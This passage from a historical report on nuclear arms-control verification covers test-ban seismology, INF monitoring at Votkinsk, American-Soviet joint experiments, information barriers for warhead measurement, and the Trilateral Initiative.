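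Politics probably mattered more than these odds. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that Kennedy would have considered six inspections or even five if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them. But his science adviser, Wiesner, complained in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* that Washington had no clear position on many of those arrangements. The Senate might well have rejected a low number. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He withdrew his offer on 15 July 1963, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records, and within weeks the three powers signed a treaty that left underground testing legal.

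More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor underground explosions as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. Better seismology in 1963 might not have saved the comprehensive ban, given the opposition to it, but the pessimistic estimates gave its opponents a strong argument.

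### Twenty years of rehearsal

Scientists continued to meet under the disarmament conference in Geneva. After one meeting in 1973, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. Their idea for a permanent group led to the Group of Scientific Experts, which the conference created in July 1976 with members from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). By 1986 a Chinese expert was also attending.

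The group had to specify a network of seismic stations, the communications between them, and the centres that would process the data. This task was narrower than the one in 1958 because the scientists did not have to agree on whether the system would be good enough for a treaty.

They designed two levels of reporting. Every station would routinely send a few numbers for each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude. It would supply the full recording only on request, for events of particular interest. This was necessary in the 1970s because the stations sent their reports by telex over the world's weather network.

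The group tested its designs in three global trials, using mostly natural earthquakes. In the first, in 1984, participants exchanged the short reports. In the second, in 1991, they added full recordings, and experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data. The third began in January 1995 with a single prototype data centre in place of the four. It was still running when states adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the treaty organisation's centre in Vienna took over from the prototype on 20 February 2000, according to North and Stead.

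National institutes did much of the work behind these trials. Livermore's experts took leading roles in developing the treaty's International Monitoring System and its plans for on-site inspection. Svein Mykkeltveit, a delegate from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, helped plan the third trial and advised Norway's foreign ministry. His colleague Ringdal (1996) credited the group with making seismology the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies. Ringdal was not a neutral judge, since he was the group's scientific secretary, but seismology did have 20 years of trials behind it, far more than the other three technologies.

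The treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, about as many as Penney had wanted. The 50 primary stations alone should detect considerably smaller events than experts of that time expected from the whole Geneva network. The monitoring system operates even though the treaty has not entered into force and the United States has not ratified it. The scientists could not bring about the political decision to stop testing, but they had a design that had already worked by the time governments were ready to negotiate.

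### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked much alike, and missiles left the factory in closed canisters, so a satellite could photograph the railway wagon but not the missile inside.

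The United States therefore stationed inspectors at the factory to watch its gate continuously, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The method, called portal-perimeter monitoring, requires a secure boundary so that anything as large as a missile must leave through the gate. Inspectors can then ignore vehicles too small to carry a missile and measure or X-ray the rest.

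According to Pregenzer and Dreicer's *Verification of Nuclear Arms Reductions* (2009), the laboratories designed and evaluated the system and tested it at a facility on Kirtland Air Force Base, next to Sandia. They also studied X-ray methods, worked with Soviet specialists to evaluate different approaches, and helped install the equipment at Votkinsk. The inspectors themselves belonged to a new Department of Defense agency.

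Inspectors used a neutron detector to check canisters already at missile bases, because monitoring the gate could not establish what was in them. Plutonium gives off neutrons, and many of them pass through a missile's casing and canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the neutrons outside the canister differed in number and pattern. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart without opening anything and with little disruption to the base's work. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the detector as an example of a creative technical solution.

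The method worked because the inspectors only had to distinguish between two known arrangements. It could not prove that a warhead was genuine, and an SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed.

The treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, after 13 years. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The joint commission failed to resolve the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from this that governments should raise such concerns early and in private, before their public positions harden.

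### Money, skills and coordination

No single organisation is in charge of verification in the United States. The State Department's arms-control bureau publishes its technical needs every year, the NNSA pays for much of the research, and the Defense Department and intelligence agencies have their own programmes. The NNSA's research office told the National Academies that the agencies understood one another's needs very well, but the State Department bureau said its list of needs had been largely ineffective because every agency had its own priorities. The review committee concluded that coordination depended heavily on personal relationships. There was also a gap between the government's published research plans, since the 2012 edition looked ahead only to 2017 and the next came out in December 2019.

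The laboratories are also losing practical knowledge. The United States shut down its last plutonium production reactors in 1987 and no longer has large uranium enrichment plants of its own. The people who ran such plants are retiring, and their successors have mostly worked at laboratory scale. In response, the NNSA started a stewardship programme, whose budget rose from $22.5 million in 2020 to $60 million in 2021. It also runs test beds, where researchers can try out sensors on real processes and inspection teams can train. Other agencies may use them free of charge.

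The committee then examined classified material, and the public summary of its final report, the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023), confirmed its earlier findings. The committee found that methods for confirming warheads were not yet mature and recommended a dedicated test bed for them. The NNSA had not always given the laboratories enough support to take full part in an international partnership on verifying disarmament, and there had been no lasting joint research with Russia or China. The National Academies also warned that urgent threats were crowding out preparation for distant ones, although the committee's chair noted in the preface that attention to and funding for arms-control monitoring had recently grown.

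Since New START expired, the laboratories have had no American-Russian treaty inspections to prepare for, but some technical work continues. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Nonproliferation and Arms Control* describes a detector that checks whether an object contains more than 500 grams of weapons-grade plutonium. It also argues that traditional arms control will not be enough on its own, and puts more emphasis on reducing risk and uncertainty. The committee had recommended steady funding regardless of relations between governments, so that the tools would be ready when negotiators needed them, but it is not yet clear whether Washington will follow that advice during the present lull.

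### Can weapons laboratories judge limits on weapons?

Critics object that weapons laboratories have an interest in the weapons they assess. A test ban threatened their central activity. Donald Kerr, a former director of Los Alamos, called testing "intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems". Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the leading figures at Livermore in the 1950s, campaigned against a ban, but Lawrence was still one of the three American delegates at Geneva in 1958. Burr and Montford describe pressure on Kennedy from both the laboratories and the Pentagon. In January 1963, the day talks about inspections broke up, Teller told Republican congressmen that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium.

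Teller also prompted the most damaging technical argument against the ban. At his suggestion, physicists at RAND worked out how a state might hide an underground test. If it set off the bomb in a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of cracking, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. Soviet scientists were outraged that a country supposedly seeking a ban had spent money on ways to evade it. An American review panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 confirmed the effect, but it was smaller than the theory had predicted. The effect was also difficult to exploit. An American project to dig a cavity for an explosion of just a tenth of a kiloton was supposed to take a year and cost $3.2 million, but by 1965 more than that had been spent and construction had not started.

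The laboratories' defenders reply that only people who have designed weapons know what cheating would look like. Reinhardt, who worked at Sandia, argues that this experience lets the United States interpret other countries' activities. The cavity theory supports the point. Bethe's panel had ignored deliberate evasion, and opponents of the ban were the ones who identified a physically sound way to cheat. Bethe, who favoured a ban, helped present the theory to the Soviet delegation.

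This defence justifies consulting weapons designers about how a state might cheat, but it gives them no special authority on how many earthquakes occur in Siberia, and the worst mistakes of 1959 were of that second kind. The laboratories did not make those mistakes alone, since Romney worked for the Air Force. Wider research in seismology did much to correct them. American support for basic seismology was about $0.7 million a year before 1960. The government then increased it enormously and paid for a network of about 125 standard stations, most of them abroad, whose records helped to show that the early estimates were wrong.

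Independent assessment is still hard to arrange. At least seven of the ten members of the National Academies committee in its final phase worked or had worked for national laboratories. The Department of Energy paid for the study, and the committee's first chair, a Sandia retiree, left to run the NNSA. The committee recommended more support for the laboratories' verification work. That may well be good advice, but the United States seems to have few experts in this field who have never depended on the laboratories for a living.

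## What did joint experiments by American and Soviet scientists show?

Between 1986 and 1989, American and Soviet scientists tried three ways of checking limits on nuclear weapons. First, a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Then each government let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions. Finally, the private group and the Academy looked for a warhead on a Soviet cruiser. Most of the measurements worked, but it is harder to establish whether they changed what governments did.

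### A limit of 150 kilotons

The seismic stations and the measured explosions grew out of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), verification had little to do with the choice of that limit. The head of the American arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but Secretary of State Kissinger raised the figure because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists abroad could have monitored compliance with any of these limits. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the treaty remained unratified.

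Seismologists estimated a test's yield, or explosive power, from its magnitude, using formulas like those the two sides had argued over in 1959. A formula derived at one test site needs a correction before it fits another, because the rock differs. The United States had derived its formula mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs much less, so without a correction a legal Soviet test looks too large. The Nevada formula had given a yield of 300 kilotons for an American explosion in Alaska that was actually 80 kilotons.

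In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that Soviet tests needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested because they did not want to underestimate Soviet yields. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations, and throughout the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed these accusations on a failure to account for geology. Soviet readers had trouble following the debate because censors cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, even when they defended the Soviet Union.

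The estimates also had random errors. American officials described seismic methods as accurate to a "factor of two", which means that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test should lie between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union might therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. But as van der Vink and Paine point out, the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less is only about one in 40. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would appear legal about 21% of the time, and four such tests would all appear legal about 0.2% of the time. An honest country testing exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would have half its tests estimated above it.

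These odds assume that the correction for the rock is right. An error in that correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, so more tests do not reduce it. Comparing the seismic signal with the known yield of a test at the same site can correct the error. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, which the United States was holding back partly because it lacked those data.

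### Private seismometers at the test sites

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same, but it declined. The following May the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor both countries' test sites. The NRDC had no seismologists, so it recruited them from universities. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the American side, and the Academy's vice-president, Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, led the Soviet side. That July, when the first instruments were in place, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1986) that Cochran hoped to show that foreigners could run stations on Soviet soil to monitor a test ban.

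*The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (2018), a Russian history by Amramina and Pilipenko, describes three stations that formed a triangle around the Semipalatinsk site, 200 to 300 kilometres from it. In 1987 the team moved the seismometers into boreholes about 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise. A matching triangle of stations around the Nevada site began operating in early 1988. The Soviet seismologists had to choose the station locations there using information from their American colleagues, because the State Department would not let them into Nevada.

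The teams then set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes to calibrate the stations. Three stations were enough to detect an explosion of about 10 tonnes, or 0.01 kilotons, and Soviet seismologists could locate explosions at either site to within three to five kilometres. The measurements also confirmed the difference in geology. At equal distances, waves from an explosion in Kazakhstan should be more than twice as large as those from an equal explosion in Nevada. During one trial in Kazakhstan, the recorder began to move two minutes before the scheduled explosion, and many of those present thought it had gone off early. A seismologist from San Diego immediately recognised the signal as a distant earthquake, and the explosion followed on schedule.

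This was strong evidence about monitoring a known test site from nearby stations, but it did not show that anyone could monitor the whole Soviet Union, where a violator might test elsewhere or muffle the explosion in a cavity. Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that seismologists in both countries already knew most of the results, and that the project's main value was to demonstrate them in public. The organisers did this deliberately. They invited three members of Congress and a group of reporters to a calibration explosion, and a few days later Velikhov took the visitors to see the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk.

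The White House was not persuaded. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Moscow seemed willing, but the administration rejected the plan, even as a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. The project had a more lasting effect on science. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to set up a joint network, which had 11 stations working in the former Soviet Union by 1993.

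### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which requires access to the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable down it. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock, crushing the cable and short-circuiting it from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface track the cable's shrinking length, which shows how far the shock wave has travelled at each moment. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave through the same rock, so analysts can estimate the yield by fitting a formula from earlier American tests to a few milliseconds of data.

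This method also infers the yield from the movement of rock, although officials called it a "direct" measurement. At about 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the crushed point of the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on the time window analysts use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, a window of 4.5 milliseconds gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while a window of 3.7 milliseconds gave 60. Analysts knew which window to use from previous tests in similar rock.

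| Method | Stated uncertainty | 95% range for a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, one type of wave, uncalibrated site | Factor of 2 | 75–300 kilotons |
| Seismic, three independent measures combined | Factor of 1.5, random error only | 100–225 kilotons |
| Seismic, calibrated site with stations inside the country | Comparable to CORRTEX | About 115–195 kilotons |
| CORRTEX, above 50 kilotons and in familiar rock | Factor of 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons |

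Reducing the uncertainty from a factor of two to a factor of 1.3 would cut the chance of a 200-kiloton test appearing legal from 21% to less than 2%. But in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well as CORRTEX. A Soviet journal later published the yields of past tests, which supported this conclusion. Four of the yields could be compared with recordings from a Norwegian station, and all four agreed to within a factor of 1.3.

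At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to compare the methods in a Joint Verification Experiment, with one nuclear test in each country. According to a White House statement of 17 August 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), the United States hoped to give Moscow the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX. Soviet officials still thought distant seismometers were good enough, but they had said they would reconsider their opposition to on-site measurement if someone could show that it revealed nothing else about the bomb.

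The arrangements took up 105 pages. The Los Angeles Times, in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, described 45 Soviet staff working in the Nevada desert, their trailers behind an orange plastic fence that Americans could cross only by invitation. American military aircraft flew a drilling rig to Semipalatinsk. Each side gave the other rock cores and the yields of five past tests. These data may have mattered as much as the explosions, because they supplied the calibration that seismic methods had lacked.

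The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one in September. In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, slightly above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had given 140. TASS gladly reported that the American method had detected an American "violation". C. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, said that the yield was clearly below the threshold. The readings are consistent, since a method with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 can easily give 163 for a 140-kiloton explosion. Washington had judged similar readings from Soviet tests more harshly. It also refused to release the yield of the Soviet test, though Moscow had no objection.

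The negotiators finished a new verification protocol in June 1990. It allowed on-site measurement and inspection, and let the visiting side use three seismic stations in the testing country. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American inspectors never used CORRTEX on a Soviet explosion under the treaty.

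### A warhead off Yalta

The search for a warhead at sea concerned sea-launched cruise missiles, which were holding up the START talks. The nuclear and conventional versions often look identical, and many kinds of ship can carry them. The Soviet government wanted limits and said it could verify them. The US government was ahead in deploying the missiles and thought verification impossible. The US Navy, which never confirms or denies that a ship has nuclear weapons aboard, did not want Soviet inspectors on its decks.

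Scientists could detect a warhead by its radiation, but they disagreed about the range. One Soviet academician claimed that detectors worked at distances of kilometres. *Detecting nuclear warheads*, a joint theoretical study by Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990), estimated a range of tens of metres for an ordinary unshielded warhead. Cochran and Velikhov arranged a trial, and on 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy provided the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile aboard. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011), Gorbachev had overruled the head of the Sarov weapons laboratory to make the warhead available.

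Cochran's team placed a germanium detector, which measures the energy of each gamma ray, on the launch tube about 70 centimetres from the warhead. They had permission to record for ten minutes. With a KGB officer standing over them, they stretched this to 24 by adding set-up and calibration periods. The spectrum showed both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Soviet helicopters flew past with neutron detectors. The seven instruments performed very differently:

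| Instrument | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium gamma detector | On the launch tube | Identified the warhead; estimated reach above the tube 4–5 metres |
| Three smaller or less precise gamma detectors | Close to the warhead | Added little |
| Soviet neutron detectors on helicopters | About 30 and 76 metres from the ship | Detected the warhead at both distances |
| Large Soviet gamma detector | On a vessel passing alongside | Detected the ship but not the warhead |
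| Soviet gamma "telescope" on a truck | On shore | Failed, though it had reportedly located the warhead at 12 metres in port |

Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, calculated that the germanium detector could have identified plutonium from up to 12 metres in front of the tube but only three metres to the side. Simply counting all the gamma rays would not have extended this range reliably, because the background radiation varied by about a factor of two across the ship.

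The helicopter results are less reliable at the longer distance. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) reports that the Soviet team recorded 6.9 neutrons a second above background from the launcher at 30 metres, well above the detection threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres they recorded 2.9, against a threshold of 2.7. If the signal weakened with the square of the distance, it should have fallen to about 1.1, so a chance fluctuation in the background probably raised the reading. On the closer pass, the reading from a part of the ship with no warhead was also right at the threshold.

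The conditions were also favourable because, as Fetter and von Hippel (1990) note in *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead*, the launcher was unshielded and stood in the open above the deck. Thick tungsten inside the tube could have hidden the warhead, although inspectors might have found the shielding by checking whether gamma rays could pass through the tube. The experiment therefore supported a fairly modest agreement, in which inspectors board a ship and check particular launchers. It did not show how to search an ocean or how to prove that a ship had no warhead hidden below deck.

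The same helicopters could also be used without the consent of the country being monitored. Belyaev and colleagues disclosed that the Soviet navy had used the system to monitor American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, as a form of national technical means, and had detected nuclear weapons on some of them. At Yalta the system became part of a cooperative experiment because the Soviet side published how it worked and what it had recorded.

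The Americans concluded that their spectrum did not expose sensitive design details, because many combinations of materials and thicknesses fitted it equally well. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran heard that scientists at Livermore had compared the spectrum with a library of American designs and worked out that the warhead had two stages. An experienced weapons laboratory could therefore learn more from even a short measurement than outside physicists could.

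### Would the same policies have followed anyway?

The evidence of an effect on policy is weakest for the cruiser experiment. In September 1989, two months after it, the two governments agreed to set the cruise-missile dispute aside and continue with START. Cochran then suggested to General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies store their tactical nuclear weapons ashore. Powell objected, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. Yet in September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President Bush announced that the United States would remove such weapons from its surface ships, and Gorbachev followed within days. They did this without a treaty or joint verification, so the earlier lack of verification had evidently not been the decisive obstacle.

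Cochran still argues that a demonstration in front of the press and politicians influences policy-makers more than any report can. The seismic project gives his view some support. American instruments were running beside a Soviet test site two years before the governments' experiment, at a time when the Soviet defence and weapons ministries opposed agreements on monitoring tests. But Gorbachev had already stopped testing and wanted to prove he was serious. The project probably made his offer harder to dismiss, and it set a precedent for foreign seismic stations, but it did not bring Washington any closer to a complete ban.

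According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the comparison of methods in the Joint Verification Experiment made the protocol possible, and the protocol led to ratification. The first claim is plausible, because Soviet officials had asked for proof that on-site measurement was harmless and accepted it after seeing it done. But the political decision on ratification came before the experiment. By 1988 the White House was calling ratification a long-standing goal, and the summit had approved the experiment as a route to it. Without the experiment, ratification might well have come later or with a different protocol, but there is little sign that the experiment changed either government's mind about whether to ratify.

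Van der Vink and Paine take a harsher view, arguing that Washington chose CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. The method requires drilling a hole beside a bomb at a known location, so it cannot find a secret test. It is also less accurate for small explosions. In *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-shock Algorithm*, Pound and Kent (1990) estimated an uncertainty of 33% at 10 kilotons and 57% at one kiloton. Years spent on CORRTEX therefore did little to prepare for a lower limit or a full ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that for officials who hoped to slow progress towards a ban, "the inherent limitations of CORRTEX are regarded as virtues".

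Van der Vink worked for the university seismic consortium and Paine for the NRDC, so both had a stake in the rival method. Gaffney's account is harder to discount because he had served in the administration. The White House also said openly, in a statement on the day of the Nevada explosion, that the United States must continue to test. Some officials may have sincerely wanted a more accurate method while others valued the delay. Soviet motives were also mixed. A foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow had gone along partly to avoid offending Washington while it sought agreements on other weapons. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, judges that politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification generally, and the threshold treaty fits that judgement well.

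The scientists who took part tend to value the experiment for the contact and trust it built between the two sides. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said its main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director at Snezhinsk, recalls in the James Martin Center's *Joint Verification Experiment* that the two sides built trust by working step by step. These are recollections by people who went on to cooperate, so they may make the work sound smoother than it was. In July 1988 Soviet inspectors found undeclared tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed to take home. The State Department did not let the three return, and the experiment went ahead on schedule.

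## How can inspectors confirm a secret without learning it?

Weapons scientists apparently learned more from the gamma-ray spectrum of the *Slava*'s warhead than the people who recorded it had expected. Measurements that can confirm an object is a warhead can also reveal its design. The host wants to keep that design from its rival, and is legally required to keep it from everyone else, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

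The American-Russian treaties largely avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. Their inspections "mostly involved simple measurement" (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). But if a treaty limited warheads in storage or required the parties to dismantle them, inspectors would have no missiles or silos to count, only sealed containers and the host's word for what was inside.

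### Attributes and templates

One approach is to agree on a few unclassified properties, called attributes, that a warhead or one of its parts should have. The equipment then reports only whether the object has them. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes three attributes that American, Russian and IAEA experts chose: the object contains plutonium, the plutonium is weapons-grade, and there is more of it than an agreed minimum.

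A germanium detector can check the first two, because the relative strengths of plutonium's gamma rays show the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. In American and Russian weapons, that ratio is below 0.1. Measuring the mass also requires a neutron counter. Most of the neutrons come from plutonium-240, so the equipment estimates the amount of that isotope and uses the ratio to calculate the total plutonium mass.

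Attribute measurement doesn't require a real warhead for comparison, and engineers can calibrate the equipment with unclassified plutonium. Its main weakness is that the host knows the thresholds. If the minimum is 2 kilograms of plutonium, a host could remove 1.4 kilograms from an object containing 3.5 and still pass. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass too. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the host therefore knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected.

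The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a detailed radiation fingerprint of a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. This can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that some of the material is missing. But the fingerprint is secret, and the reference warhead must be genuine, because if the host supplies a fake, every matching fake will pass too.

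Specialists call this the initialization problem. Inspectors could address it by picking the reference warhead from a missile in service, since a state that armed its missiles with dummies would put its own defence at risk. This makes a fake less likely but does not rule it out.

### Inside an information barrier

Both approaches usually need an information barrier, because the equipment has to take a secret measurement before it can give an answer that is safe to share. The best-documented design is AVNG, a plutonium-measuring system that Langner and colleagues helped specify. It uses ordinary safeguards instruments with much protection around them.

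The container goes into a shielded enclosure with the germanium detector and the neutron counter. A shielded cable carries the signals to computers in a shielded cabinet. The shielding keeps radio signals from carrying secrets out or commands in. The computers do as little as possible. They run programs from read-only memory and have no hard drives. They store measurements only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The two detectors work at the same time so that secret data stay in memory only briefly.

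The computers compare the results with the thresholds and send the answers to coloured lights through a data barrier, a one-way link that lets only the agreed signals out. The operator has no keyboard, only a few simple switches for choosing a measurement. A separate device, the security watchdog, controls the power. If anyone opens a door during a secret measurement, the watchdog cuts the power and the data disappear.

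In secure mode, inspectors see only the lights. The system also has an open mode for unclassified objects, which shows the full spectrum and the calculated mass. Inspectors can use this mode to check the equipment against plutonium whose properties they know.

### Who supplies the equipment?

The host must certify the equipment, which means making sure that it cannot reveal any secret. The inspector must authenticate it, which means making sure that its lights show the correct result. Each side would find its task easiest if it built the equipment itself and never let the other side touch it.

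The host usually supplies and keeps the equipment, because foreign electronics beside a warhead might contain a hidden recorder. The inspector then has to worry about a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever the device measures. Once the device has measured a warhead, the inspector cannot take it home to check, because its memory might still hold secrets. Anything that would show the inspector more of the device's inner workings also creates another way for secrets to leak.

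American engineers ran into this conflict with two early prototypes, although nobody was trying to cheat. Langner and colleagues report that intermittent faults appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, the only mode that gave diagnostic information, and the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. At a real inspection, a red light caused by a loose cable could look like evidence of cheating. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes to the host alone, through another one-way link, so that the inspector would know the host was only reading the machine, not altering it.

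AVNG's designers tried to prevent the machine from giving accurate results in open mode but false ones when the container is classified. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains that the control computer has information on whether the container is classified, but the measuring computer does not. Data can pass only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measurement should be the same in both modes. A dishonest builder might still program the measuring computer to recognise the test sources by their radiation.

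Random selection is another partial remedy. Suppose the host supplies ten identical circuit modules, and the inspector picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine away to examine. If the host has tampered with one module, there is only a one in ten chance that the inspector picks it for the measurement. If the host has tampered with all ten, all nine modules the inspector examines will contain evidence of it. The method works only if the inspector can recognise tampering, which is hard with modern electronics. Thron and colleagues accept that authentication will generally not give absolute confidence and recommend many layers of checks.

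### The Trilateral Initiative

AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the IAEA to permanently monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium from weapons, even while the material's shape or composition was still secret. The United States had already put 12 tonnes of such material under voluntary safeguards in 1993, but it could have withdrawn it at will.

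*The Trilateral Initiative*, by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout, describes how the parties chose how much to verify. The easiest option was to accept only unclassified material, and the hardest was to follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The parties also considered confirming that each object was a particular type of warhead or component, but this raised greater security concerns, and the IAEA would have needed authenticated templates. They settled on accepting classified objects without trying to establish whether the objects were warheads or warhead parts. The IAEA could have said that weapons-grade plutonium had gone into monitored storage, but not that a country had dismantled a weapon.

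The experts also needed to decide how small a loss the system should detect. They assumed that the return of about 1% of the monitored stock to weapons could signal a strategic change, and used that figure to plan their samples, although the parties never formally adopted it. After storage, the plutonium would go in sealed containers to a plant with a monitored boundary. The plant would remove the plutonium's secret properties, and the IAEA would apply its ordinary safeguards to whatever came out.

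Shea writes that by November 2001 the two countries were close to a model agreement on how the IAEA would do this, while Rockwood describes the negotiation as completed. The new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in the project, and in 2002 the parties declared it a success and ended it. Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could still be the basis for actual agreements, but neither country has signed one.

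In its final report, the working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. The Americans had built two prototypes, one in 1999 and another, which measured six attributes, in 2000. At the second demonstration, they measured a real weapon component while Russian visitors watched the lights. But the report was optimistic, because the Russian-built system, meant for a storage site in Russia, did not yet exist. Smith records in *AVNG* that all three parties took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and the weapons institute at Sarov built it.

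Sarov demonstrated AVNG over three days in June 2009, seven years after the Initiative ended. The American observers were not allowed into the room, so they sat in a conference room with a telephone and each afternoon watched a video of that morning's work. To confirm that the video was not an old recording, they asked the Russian operators to smile and wave at the camera at moments the observers chose, and gave them unpredictable objects to show, such as an airline baggage tag. The observers also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next.

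Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that every measurement produced the correct pattern of lights. A 3.5-kilogram source of weapons-grade plutonium passed all three tests, with thresholds of 2 kilograms for the mass and 0.1 for the isotope ratio. Other sources had too little plutonium or too much plutonium-240, and one contained no plutonium but gave off neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays. AVNG treated containers without grooves in their sides as classified, so on the last day the operators filled in the grooves on one container and measured it again in secure mode. The system also shut down correctly when they opened a door or cut the power.

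This is good evidence that the design worked on known objects, but much weaker evidence that AVNG would have detected cheating, because Russian staff had built the machine, made the plutonium sources and operated the camera. The American observers gained confidence largely because they had helped write the specifications and followed the project for years. An inspector from a country that had not taken part would have had less basis for confidence.

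### A mock bomb in Norway

Inspectors also have to follow a warhead through the buildings where its owner takes it apart. Britain and Norway began studying how to do this in 2007, in what they describe as the first such research by a nuclear power and a state without nuclear weapons. In their scenario, inspectors from the fictional country of "Luvania" would watch "Torland", also fictional, dismantle one of its ten remaining "Odin" class bombs. At the main exercise, in Norway in June 2009, the Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors. Swapping roles reduced the risk of revealing real secrets and let each side see the problem from the other's position. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb's plutonium.

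Under managed access, the hosts searched the inspectors, gave them other clothes (at least in theory), covered sensitive objects and read the inspectors' notes before letting them leave. The inspectors swept the rooms with radiation monitors and sealed walls and containers. To stop the hosts from swapping the seals, they added glue mixed with glitter, photographed the random pattern and later flicked between old and new photographs to spot any difference.

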